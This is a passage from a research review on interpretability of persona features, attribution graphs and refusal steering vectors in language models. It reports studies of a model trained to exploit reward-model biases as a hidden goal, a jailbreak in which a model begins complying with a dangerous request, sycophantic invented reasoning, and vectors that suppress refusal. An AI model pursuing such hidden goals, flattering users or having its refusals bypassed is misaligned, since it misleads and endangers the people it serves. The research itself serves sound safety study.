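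The tests are also somewhat lenient, because Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect.

### The Assistant and "can't answer"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the graphs they published come from those prompts.

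One graph begins with features active in almost any text formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant. When the model was given an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, with no conversation around it, it guessed pickleball. When asked as the Assistant, it apologised and declined to name a sport.

When asked which sport a person with an unfamiliar name plays, the model apologizes for not being able to answer. In the attribution graph for the first word of the apology, features for the Assistant setting directly activate a group of "can't answer" features, which promote the apology. Features for unfamiliar names add to this activation. A competing group of sports features promotes the name of a sport, but more weakly. The Assistant therefore seems to respond by default that it cannot answer.

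When the prompt named Michael Jordan instead of Batkin, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive because features for known people and known answers suppressed them. An ordinary attribution graph would not have shown this, since it contains only active features. The researchers knew which inactive features to add because they had already seen them in the Batkin graph. A persona feature that works by suppressing another feature could be just as hard to spot.

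Most of the interventions supported this account. When the researchers amplified the "known answer" features, the model assigned Batkin an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes began its answer with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. Many effects also appeared only at intervention strengths well above the features' normal activations, so the circuit, though probably real, is probably incomplete.

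The same circuit helps explain why Haiku, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar. Strongly suppressing them led the model to decline to answer.

In attribution graphs, the Assistant features promote declining to answer. Features for a familiar name can cancel this effect while the model still speaks as the Assistant, so the graphs distinguish the persona from one of its behaviors.

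### A hidden goal attached to the Assistant

The closest published case to a persona feature with several behaviours comes from the same study. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which grade answers during training. The training data included documents about a fictional study that listed these biases. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of them, such as a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. The model also began to act on listed biases that it had not been rewarded for acting on.

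Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that, in ordinary text, is active almost exclusively where the text discusses the fictional study or its biases. In conversations, it was active in all 100 prompts they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they removed the conversation format. Five more features related to the biases were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations. In the graphs, these features get their input mainly from features for the Assistant setting and for AI. The training had apparently made the goal a permanent part of the Assistant character.

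The researchers then traced three of the resulting behaviours.

| Behaviour | What the bias features combine with | Effect of suppressing them |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem just written | Poetry features | Probability falls from about 48% to 12% |
| Urging the user to call 9-1-1 or to vote, after a question about law schools | Law features | 9-1-1 falls from 42% to 6% of answers, voting from 56% to 0% |
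| Recommending chocolate for soup | Mostly separate recipe features | The answer changes to "vegetables" |

In the poetry graph, the bias features and the poetry features together activate features for adding something to a finished text. In the law graph, the bias features and the law features together activate features for phrases like "by the way", and separate features for contacting the authorities and for civic participation. The bias features look much like a common trigger that is always present, with the topic determining which features it activates. But the 9-1-1 and voting answers also share a step, because both begin with the same kind of abrupt change of subject.

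In the chocolate graph, by contrast, the bias features do promote "chocolate", but several stronger routes bypass them, including direct ones from features for herbs and aromatics. The model had been trained to show this behaviour, while the rhymes and the 9-1-1 advice were only on the list of biases. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that this training created a "hardwired" route beside the general one. Even so, suppressing the bias features was enough to change the answer, so a minor route can still be decisive.

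### A child who cannot do square roots

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes, includes an attribution graph for a character explicitly assigned in the prompt. The system prompt told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student, and the user asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it did not know and suggested playing with blocks. It answered correctly when it had no system prompt or was told it was a graduate student.

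In the graph, "preschool student" activates features for children of preschool age, although the prompt never mentions age. These features activate others for role-playing as a child, which strengthen "I don't know". To check this, the researchers amplified one of the child features threefold and asked the model its age. The model said it was five, whereas it would normally have said it was an AI.

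A second feature, for problems that "cannot easily be solved", affects the same path. It is also active for the graduate student, who still answers, so it does not produce the refusal by itself. It is inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschooler answers, and activating it there made the preschooler more likely to decline. The child role's effect on the answer therefore depends partly on how hard the problem seems.

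Both the child role and the default Assistant can therefore lead the model to say that it does not know. The two characters may do this through some of the same downstream features, but the feature labels alone are not enough to tell. Anthropic presents the child graph only as a preliminary result from a single prompt.

### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph usually explains one token of one prompt, but a trait appears across many prompts. Researchers can repeat the tracing, as they have done to compare graphs across eight personas, but large feature dictionaries make comparison difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them, because the dictionary had split "say 'during'" into many narrower features. It might similarly split one villain mechanism into medical and financial versions,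 and two behaviours that share a circuit would then appear to use separate ones.

Another approach ignores prompts and uses the fixed weights between features. For a persona feature $s$, the product $V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t$ (with the relevant decoder vectors added together for a cross-layer transcoder) gives a list of everything it could directly activate. Much of the list is meaningless, because features that never occur together can still have large weights between them. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature, many had no clear relation to games. They got a more sensible list by adjusting each weight for how often the two features are active together:

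$$V'_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]} \, V_{st}$$

The adjustment handles suppression badly. If one feature reliably keeps another inactive, the two are never active together, and their connection gets a weight of zero. The adjustment also leaves out routes through attention.

### What fixed attention hides

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can show what information an attention head moved but not why it attended to that position. If a persona feature works by directing attention to different parts of the prompt, the graph doesn't show that effect.

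The same intervention on features can have opposite effects on safety, depending on whether attention is held fixed. Lindsey and colleagues found this in a jailbreak where Haiku starts to comply with a dangerous request, then breaks off with "However". Features that mark the start of a new sentence help produce the "However". When the researchers set these features to zero and held attention fixed, the model refused more directly. When they let attention respond to the change, the model kept complying.

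In another example, a user gave the model a wrong answer to a hard calculation, and the model worked backwards from it to invent a supporting step. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features for sycophancy, the trait of telling users what they want to hear, made the model attend to the user's answer, but they could not test this with their graphs.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to attention. A head decides how much to take from an earlier position by computing a score from the vectors at the two positions. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs, apart from bias and error terms:

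$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i \, a_j \, \left(v_i^\top W_{QK} \, v_j\right)$$

where $i$ runs over features at the current position, $j$ over features at the earlier one, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the important heads had large terms for "opposite" features at the current position. Suppressing those features made the model offer synonyms of "small".

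A similar calculation could show whether a villain feature makes heads attend to the vulnerable details in a user's message. It would be incomplete, because a head's attention to one position also depends on the scores of the other positions. Kamath and colleagues also had to replace transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so the steps through MLPs are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt being studied. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also splits attention scores into feature contributions, and reports how much of each score remains unexplained.

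### Graphs that begin with an added vector

All the graphs described so far trace backwards from an output token. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) builds one that starts from a vector added to the residual stream, which is much closer to showing what a persona direction activates.

The method multiplies two rates for each feature: how fast the feature changes as steering gets stronger, and how fast the output measure $m$ changes as the feature does. Added up over all the features at one layer, the products give the total effect of a small increase in the steering strength $\alpha$:

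$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_f \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_f} \, \frac{\partial a_f}{\partial \alpha} + \text{error terms}$$

If a feature rises by 2 for each unit of steering, and $m$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of the feature, the feature's contribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1.0$. A feature that rises by 10 but affects nothing later contributes zero. If steering lowers a feature by 2 per unit, and that feature lowers $m$ by 0.5 per unit, the contribution is $(-2) \times (-0.5) = 1.0$. The method can therefore detect features that steering switches off, which ordinary graphs tend to miss.

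As in EAP-IG, the researchers cover the whole range of steering strengths, then divide by the total change in $m$ to get each feature's importance. An edge from feature $f$ to a later feature $g$ has three factors instead of two: the effect of steering on $f$, of $f$ on $g$, and of $g$ on the output.

Researchers used this method to study Gemma 3 27B's odd ability to detect concepts injected into its activations. They added a vector for a concept such as bread at layer 37 of the model's 62 layers, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the usual prompt, it detected about 39% of injected thoughts and never reported one when there was none.

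The attribution graph for bread starts with both food-related and more general features at layer 37. These feed many features that the researchers call evidence carriers, which converge on one feature in layer 45. That feature normally promotes the answer "No", and the carriers suppress it. Consistent with this, experiments outside the graph found that resetting up to 200 such "gate" features to their values without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. A similar reduction required resetting about 441,000 evidence carriers.

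Some carriers were shared between concepts, and others were more specific. For instance, a feature for informal interjections responded to bread, trees, monuments and constellations, while one for geological terms responded mainly to granite. Here many different vectors lead to one behaviour through the same few gates, whereas the question about personas is how one vector leads to many behaviours.

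In the study, the model could often name the injected concept if the researchers began its answer with a sentence accepting that there was an injected thought. Resetting the gates had reduced detection by about three quarters, but it reduced correct naming by only a fifth, from 57.7% to 46.2%. One added vector therefore supports detection and naming through largely different later mechanisms. However, naming may be especially easy to separate, because adding a "bread" direction can promote the word "bread" without much further processing.

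### Features for keeping a secret

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, looked for deception across 100 prompts. In each prompt, they gave Qwen3 4B a secret key and an instruction to keep it hidden, then asked for the key. They counted an answer as deceptive if the model withheld it.

Researchers followed edges by hand from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" to the output and noted features related to secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept a feature if steering it changed an answer from deceptive to non-deceptive or the reverse. This produced 112 features, and the ten most common each appeared in 55% to 95% of the prompts.

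Suppressing those ten features together made the model reveal the key in every case where it had withheld it. Amplifying them made the model withhold the key in only 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, and had the opposite of the intended effect in half of the cases where it had already withheld it. The ten features also had many edges between them, and two, for obscuring information and for confidentiality, accounted for far more of the inputs than the others. Suppressing just these two also made the model reveal every key it had withheld, while suppressing other pairs from the ten did so for an average of 46% of keys.

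There is fairly good evidence that these features matter for keeping a secret, and the connections recur across prompts, since Lim and colleagues kept only those present in at least 30% of the graphs. The evidence that the features produce deception is weak, because a model that withholds a password when instructed to is obeying, and suppressing a "confidentiality" feature may just make it forget the instruction.

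The selection is also partly circular, because the researchers chose the features with the same kind of steering test they later used to evaluate them. They drew their control groups from the same 112 features, so the comparison shows that the top ten are stronger than the others, but not that an equally strong push on unrelated features would have less effect. They also tested only one strength in each direction, multiplying a feature's activation by 6 or −4. Many answers changed in the wrong direction, which suggests that at least the upward push disrupted the model as well as steering it.

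### Neurons as an alternative

Some of these difficulties come from the learned dictionary, which may not be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They used the neurons' activations before the MLP mixes them together to produce its output, whereas earlier comparisons had often used the output itself. Their gradient method holds attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed, much as attribution graphs do.

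In a test of subject-verb agreement, keeping only about 200 neurons active preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, and disabling those neurons removed nearly all of it. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy. Because neurons are part of the model, circuits made from them have no reconstruction errors and no error nodes.

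The researchers also repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' best-known graphs, in which the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state as Texas. They found 257 important neurons, and the 23 they picked out with meaningful descriptions fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched their supposed roles.

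Tracing neurons is useful for studying persona features mainly because fine-tuning changes a model's weights but leaves it with the same set of neurons. Researchers could trace a model before and after it became misaligned without training a new dictionary or relying on an old one. The circuits might not stay small, though, because choosing between "is" and "are" is a much simpler task than answering like a villain. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so researchers would still need a way to group them.

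## What would distinguish one shared computation from many circuits with a common trigger?

Patching and attribution graphs can trace how a persona-selecting feature produces one behaviour on one set of prompts. To learn whether power-seeking and dangerous health advice share a mechanism, researchers have to compare the traces for the two behaviours. This comparison can mislead, since two circuits may share most of their parts only because every task needs those parts, or may do the same thing with few parts in common.

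### Four possibilities

Suppose a villain direction makes a model give power-seeking answers to questions about politics and dangerous answers to questions about medicines. If the computation is shared, the same later components might compute which answer would do the most harm in each case, with the model's ordinary language circuits producing the wording. If the direction is only a common trigger, separate components produce the power-seeking answers and the dangerous medical answers.

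An intermediate possibility is a shared hub with branches, in which a few components read the direction regardless of the question and pass their results to components that each serve one behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports something like this for three modes of sycophancy. The modes use largely the same attention heads, but one also uses heads of its own.

Alternatively, the direction may mostly raise the scores of certain words, with little computation after that. Once the model has written a villainous opening, it may continue that way simply because the text so far is villainous.

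| Hypothesis | Overlap between the circuits for two behaviours | Effect of ablation | Moving the effect of steering from one behaviour's prompt to the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computation | High through most of the later layers | Ablating either circuit weakens both behaviours | Works about as well as within one behaviour |
| Common trigger | No higher than for unrelated behaviours | Ablating a circuit weakens only its own behaviour | Fails |
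| Shared hub with branches | High near the direction, low further on | Ablating the hub weakens both, ablating a branch weakens one | Works in the hub, fails in the branches |
| Mostly output words | High, because both circuits are largely the direct edge to the output | Ablating later components changes little | Leaves little to move, but writing the words in by hand has a similar effect |

A real direction could mix these. Some behaviours under a trait might run through one computation while another has a circuit to itself.

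### When a direction mostly chooses words

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of the word-choosing kind outside the study of personas. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train single vectors that improve a model's mathematics when added to the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. No layers follow it, so it can only change word scores, and its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. When the researchers instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering the model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain.

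Even a vector one layer earlier worked differently from the last-layer vector. When the researchers added it after the final block, where no component could process it, its effect fell to about that of the last-layer vector. When they added it inside the block, after attention but before the MLP, it kept more than half of the gain, so most of the processing happened in the MLP.

For directions in the middle of a model, the obvious check is to compare the direction with the stored vectors of the vocabulary. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to work. If $C$ is the step that turns a state into token scores, and $d$ is the added direction, then approximately

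$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

so steering should promote the intended words when $C(d)$ gives them high scores. But some directions work without satisfying this condition. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction at layer 10 that makes a reasoning model backtrack, or stop and reconsider. The direction does not point significantly towards words like "wait", so later components must do something with it before those words become likely.

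The toxic persona direction points towards words such as "killing", so it is unclear how much of its effect is word choice. To test this, a researcher could give an unsteered model the first few words of a steered answer and let it finish. If the model still produced most of the misbehaviour, the direction would need to do little beyond choosing the opening words. Circuit searches that use teacher forcing would miss the opening's effect on the rest of the answer, because they supply the earlier words at each step.

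### The argument from character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the best-developed case for a single shared computation. It argues that a model trained to predict human writing learns to simulate many characters, because predicting what someone will say next often requires representing what that person wants and believes. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant. When training rewards an answer, the model in effect learns that the Assistant is the sort of character who would give it.

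This explains emergent misalignment well. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, and a malicious person will also misbehave on other subjects. It also explains why the broad misalignment disappears when the user's prompt in the training examples asks for insecure code, since writing the same code on request implies nothing bad about the writer.

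Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from the model's internals. Features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are active on ordinary text in which people show those traits, and adding the features makes the Assistant show the same traits. Prompts and fine-tuning change the Assistant's character through the same persona vectors. Marks and colleagues also expect training to reuse existing machinery, much as evolution adapted one forelimb into wings and flippers, because a model that can already simulate characters doesn't have to learn each new behaviour from scratch.

 

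Most of this evidence shows what activates a persona representation and that the representation affects behaviour, but doesn't examine the components that read it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, takes the persona-vector literature to show that "dedicated mechanisms" support some personas, including the evil one. A direction that controls a persona is good evidence of a dedicated signal, but that signal could feed many separate mechanisms. The direction may also combine several signals. Marks and colleagues note that the "evil" persona vector breaks down into sparse features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

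They also acknowledge that representations that survive from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate reuse. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains.

### Selection leaves the mechanism open

Even if we knew exactly which persona a model had selected, we still wouldn't know the drives and priorities behind its behaviour. A villain persona might recommend a dangerous dose out of cruelty, to gain control over the user, or because villains in stories say shocking things. These motives could produce the same answers on nearly every ordinary prompt and different answers only in rare situations where the motives conflict.

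Marks and colleagues give an example in which the same behaviour has two possible causes. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The denial would be the same in both cases, but a feature for lying might be active only when the model plays the dishonest Alice.

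*R$^2$A* (2026) separates selecting a persona from acting it out. For a context $x$ and a persona description $p$, the probability of a response $\tau$ is

$$\pi(\tau \mid x, p) = \int q(z \mid x, p)\; P(\tau \mid x, z)\, dz$$

Here $z$ is the persona state, $q$ is the probability that the model selects it, and $P$ is the probability of the response given $z$. Steering with a persona direction changes $z$. The four hypotheses concern how the later layers compute $P$, and the equation holds under all four. *R$^2$A* notes that $q$ and $P$ need not correspond to separate modules in the network.

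### Comparing two circuits

The simplest comparison counts common parts. For circuits $A$ and $B$, the two usual measures are

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \qquad\qquad \text{overlap coefficient} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

The Jaccard index and the overlap coefficient diverge when the circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 20 edges lies entirely inside one of 200, the Jaccard index is 0.10 but the overlap coefficient is 1.

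Cross-ablation tests whether the shared components matter. A researcher ablates the circuit for dangerous advice and measures power-seeking, then does the reverse. She can also keep only one behaviour's circuit and see whether it produces the other behaviour. Hanna and colleagues ran this second test across tasks in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) and found that most circuits had a faithfulness near zero on any task but their own. The exceptions were closely related tasks, such as naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. They note that a high score is not conclusive, because a circuit from another task may do well partly by leaving out components that work against the task being tested.

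Neither test establishes that shared components do the same thing in each behaviour. An attention head could pass on "be cruel" for one question and "mention money" for another. A researcher can check this by copying activations from one behaviour to another. Copying a head's whole output from a question about politics into one about medicines would also carry over the topic, so it is better to copy only the change that steering caused. If that change makes the medical answer dangerous about as effectively as a change copied from another medical question, the head probably does the same job in both behaviours. Researchers can run similar tests between models, for example by swapping attention heads between two models that became misaligned after training on different data.

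All these tests need a neutral task for comparison, as a small example shows.

### Sixty common edges

Suppose a model has 1,000 edges, and the circuits for power-seeking and dangerous advice contain 100 each. If both circuits were chosen at random, each edge in one would have a 10% chance of being in the other, so we would expect them to share 10 edges. Together they would contain 190 distinct edges, giving a Jaccard index of 10/190, or about 0.05.

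Now suppose they share 60 edges, six times the number expected by chance. The Jaccard index is 60/140, or 0.43, and the overlap coefficient is 0.60. This looks like good evidence for shared computation.

But the 60 edges could carry the villainous trait, or they could help produce fluent text in general. To test this, the researcher also finds a 100-edge circuit for a neutral task, such as answering harmless questions, then ablates the 60 edges by setting them to zero. The results might be as follows.

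| | Common edges carry the trait | Common edges serve fluent text |
|---|---|---|
| Common edges also in the neutral circuit | 6 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| Power-seeking answers after ablation | 60% → 8% | 60% → 8% |
| Dangerous advice after ablation | 50% → 6% | 50% → 6% |
| Harmless questions answered well after ablation | 90% → 88% | 90% → 15% |

Only the neutral task distinguishes the two cases, because the overlap between the two harmful circuits and the effect of ablation on the harmful behaviours are the same in both. Ablation that leaves a model unable to write a coherent sentence also stops it from writing a coherent plan to seize power.

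The right control depends on the method of ablation. If the researcher resets the edges to their unsteered values, the model returns to its ordinary behaviour, so harmless answers survive whether the edges carry only the persona or any change of style. She would then need to steer the model with a neutral direction, such as one that makes it more formal, and check whether resetting the same edges also removes the formality. If it does, the edges probably transmit any change of style.

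The control should also resemble the harmful tasks in everything except the trait. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that components selected on a symbolic task also mattered for a natural-language version of it. Both tasks had yes-or-no answers, so the result could not show whether the shared components weighed evidence or only handled the answer.

### Parts that every task needs

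The worry about general-purpose parts is well founded. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, choosing the right name, finding an object's colour in a passage, and two sets of science exam questions. Li and Subramani scored components on 1,000 examples per task and defined the task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

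If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that ablating a task's own circuit does no more damage than ablating another task's. The researchers calculated the gap for circuits of whole heads and MLPs and for circuits of single MLP neurons, scoring each kind with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching.

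| Circuit parts and scoring method | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | Mean specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLPs, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were stable from example to example but hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating those found with EAP-IG hurt performance far more than ablating random sets of the same size and composition, so a random control would have made them look like real task circuits. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

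The Gemma results show that a high overlap can mean little. In Gemma 2 2B, each example's circuit has 24 of the model's 234 components, so two circuits chosen at random would share between two and three on average. But EAP-IG filled these circuits almost entirely with MLPs, and the model has only 26 of them. Any two sets of 24 from those 26 must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.85 whatever the tasks are. Li and Subramani report averages of 0.83 and 0.88 for the two Gemma models, which is about what this would produce.

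Components that belonged to one task's circuit but not the other's were not reliably specific to that task. Ablating only these components generally harmed other tasks at least as much as the intended one. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while other tasks lost 25%.

Sparse features, which were tested only in Gemma 2 2B, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. On the name-choosing task, ablating the 256 features common to at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. The common features seem to have encoded the sentence template, while the features that determined the name varied between examples. A circuit averaged over many villainous answers could likewise capture the format of the answers but not what makes them villainous.

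The choice of method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, but the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an index of only 0.23. So it makes little sense to compare a power-seeking circuit from one study with a health-advice circuit from another if the studies used different methods.

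None of the six tasks involved steering or long answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to personas. Comparing whole components is very likely to be a problem there too, because one MLP can hold different features for different behaviours. Counting edges helps somewhat. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that tasks overlapped much less in their edges than in their components, so the same components were connected in partly different ways. *Weight Patching* (2026) found that, across six instruction-following tasks, attention heads mainly routed information while neurons stored and executed it, but the neurons that mattered were partly specific to each task. Behaviours can therefore be organised in the same way without using the same parts, and a count of common parts would score them as separate.

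### Different circuits, same mechanism

Low overlap is no easier to interpret. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. The models had to copy the word that had followed the same five-word sequence earlier in the prompt. The researchers divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, added a mixed condition, and drew three separate datasets for each of these five conditions. They then looked for circuits in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using ACDC, a method that removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. This produced 75 circuits.

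In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, but two circuits from the same band scored only 0.39. Most of the difference between bands therefore came from repeating the search on new data, so the low overlap is weak evidence that rare and common words have separate mechanisms.

To test whether the edges found in only one band specifically helped that band, the researchers then started with the edges common to all five conditions and added one band's own edges. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.76 on that band and by 0.73 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. In the smallest model, 81% carried over. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

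Exchanging activations led to the same conclusion without relying on the circuits. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from another prompt and checked whether the model then produced the other prompt's word. In the four larger models, this happened at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

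Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the mismatch to redundancy. When two routes can do the same job, the search keeps only one, and which one can depend on a trivial difference in the data. They found fairly similar results on subject-verb agreement, though they ran fewer tests.

Testing transfer in only one direction can also mislead. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits from common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. A large circuit for one harmful behaviour might similarly appear to explain a second behaviour with a much smaller circuit.

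### Scoring by component

Many studies evaluate a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of each component in it, including edges that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected edges. For the edges common to all five conditions, keeping every outgoing edge raised measured accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, where it rose from about 0.12 to nearly 1.

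The choice between scoring by component and scoring by edge matters particularly for the hub hypothesis. Suppose two behaviours share a few early components, the hub, which feed separate branches. Scoring by component would restore all the hub's outgoing edges, including those into both branches, so the hub might seem to produce both behaviours by itself. Scoring by edge would show that it does not.

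### A common trigger built on purpose

Bayat Makou and colleagues' main result was that they found no separate mechanisms, so they also checked that their tests could detect such mechanisms where they exist. They trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules, in which the first token of the prompt determined the rule. One rule required the model to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Changing only the first token could change the correct answer, so that token is a simple common trigger.

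Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads disrupted copying but spared the memorised answers, and ablating MLPs did the reverse, so the two rules depended on different parts of the model. The researchers searched for circuits in those six. Repeated searches for the same rule gave an average Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules and 0.14 expected by chance for circuits of that size. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

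So the tests can detect a common trigger, at least an obvious one. Copying from the prompt and recalling a table require different kinds of components, while power-seeking and dangerous medical advice both require a fluent, relevant answer to a question. The circuits for those last two behaviors would probably share much more, even if the villainous part of each were separate, so failing to find a split between them would be weaker evidence that none exists.

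## What carries a refusal direction to the model's words?

The fullest account of how a steering vector reaches a model's output concerns refusal, a simpler trait than villainy because a model either declines a request or doesn't. Cheng and colleagues traced refusal vectors through the later layers of three small chat models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, by comparing steered and unsteered runs of the same prompts.

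Adding the refusal vector raised the share of harmless requests that the models refused from at most 1% to at least 97%. Steering the other way raised the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer from at most 4% to between 80% and 85%.

### Three vectors, nearly the same edges

Cheng and colleagues compared three ways of finding a refusal vector. The first is a difference in means, like a persona vector, but it subtracts the average state on harmless requests from the average state on harmful ones. The other two, next-token prediction and preference optimisation, train the vector. Next-token prediction adjusts it until adding it makes the model likely to produce a set of example answers. Preference optimisation adjusts it until the model favours the intended answer in each pair. The team trained vectors only for Gemma and Llama, at the same layer as the difference in means.

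For the difference-in-means vector, about 900 of Gemma's 8,790 edges (10%) reproduced 85% of the effect on the token scores. It took 13,500 edges (11%) in Llama and 16,100 (8%) in Qwen. When the researchers steered only the edges outside the circuit, almost none of the effect remained, so those edges seem unable to produce it on their own. Cheng and colleagues call the circuits highly localised, which is fair as a proportion, but 16,100 edges are too many for a person to examine individually.

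The learned vectors needed circuits of similar size with mostly the same edges. When the team compared a smaller circuit for one vector with a larger circuit for another, roughly 90% or more of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one, compared with at most about 15% expected by chance. The researchers also steered with one vector while letting only another vector's circuit carry the effect, and most of the effect survived in every pairing. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of it.

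The vectors themselves look much less alike, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. Even 0.10 is some resemblance, because two random directions in Llama's 3,072 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Perhaps the later layers respond mainly to what the vectors share. Consistent with this, the team could set 85% to 96% of a vector's numbers to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the effect. The positions of the remaining numbers overlapped across vectors more often than chance would predict.

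That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers chose which dimensions to keep by how strongly the output responds to each one, and that depends largely on the model and the text. The agreement therefore suggests that the later layers are sensitive to the same dimensions each time, but the vectors might still differ a good deal in those dimensions.

The three vectors are not fully independent either. The team generated some of the example answers for training the learned vectors by steering the model with the difference in means, so the learned vectors may partly imitate that vector. Random circuits are also a weak control. The team did not test the circuit of a neutral vector, such as one for a more formal style, so the shared edges may carry the effects of steering at that layer in general.

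### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head does two jobs. One is to set how much it takes from each earlier position, by comparing a query computed at the current position with a key computed at each earlier one. This is the QK circuit. The other is to determine what it takes. The head computes a value at each position and adds a weighted mix of these values to the residual stream, which is the OV (output-value) circuit. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that turns a state into what the head copies from it, the head adds

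$$\text{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ for each position sum to 1. A refusal vector might change these weights so that heads attend more to the dangerous word in a request, or it might leave the weights unchanged and change what the heads copy.

The strongest edges in the circuits tend to involve copying. For the difference-in-means vector, the table gives the share of these edges that lead to each kind of destination.

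| Destination | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 0% | 7% | 6% |
| Values | 16% | 32% | 24% |
| MLPs | 50% | 53% | 56% |
| Final token scores | 34% | 8% | 14% |

In the three graphs, 69% to 81% of the edges end at queries and keys, so a random selection of edges would have consisted mostly of these.

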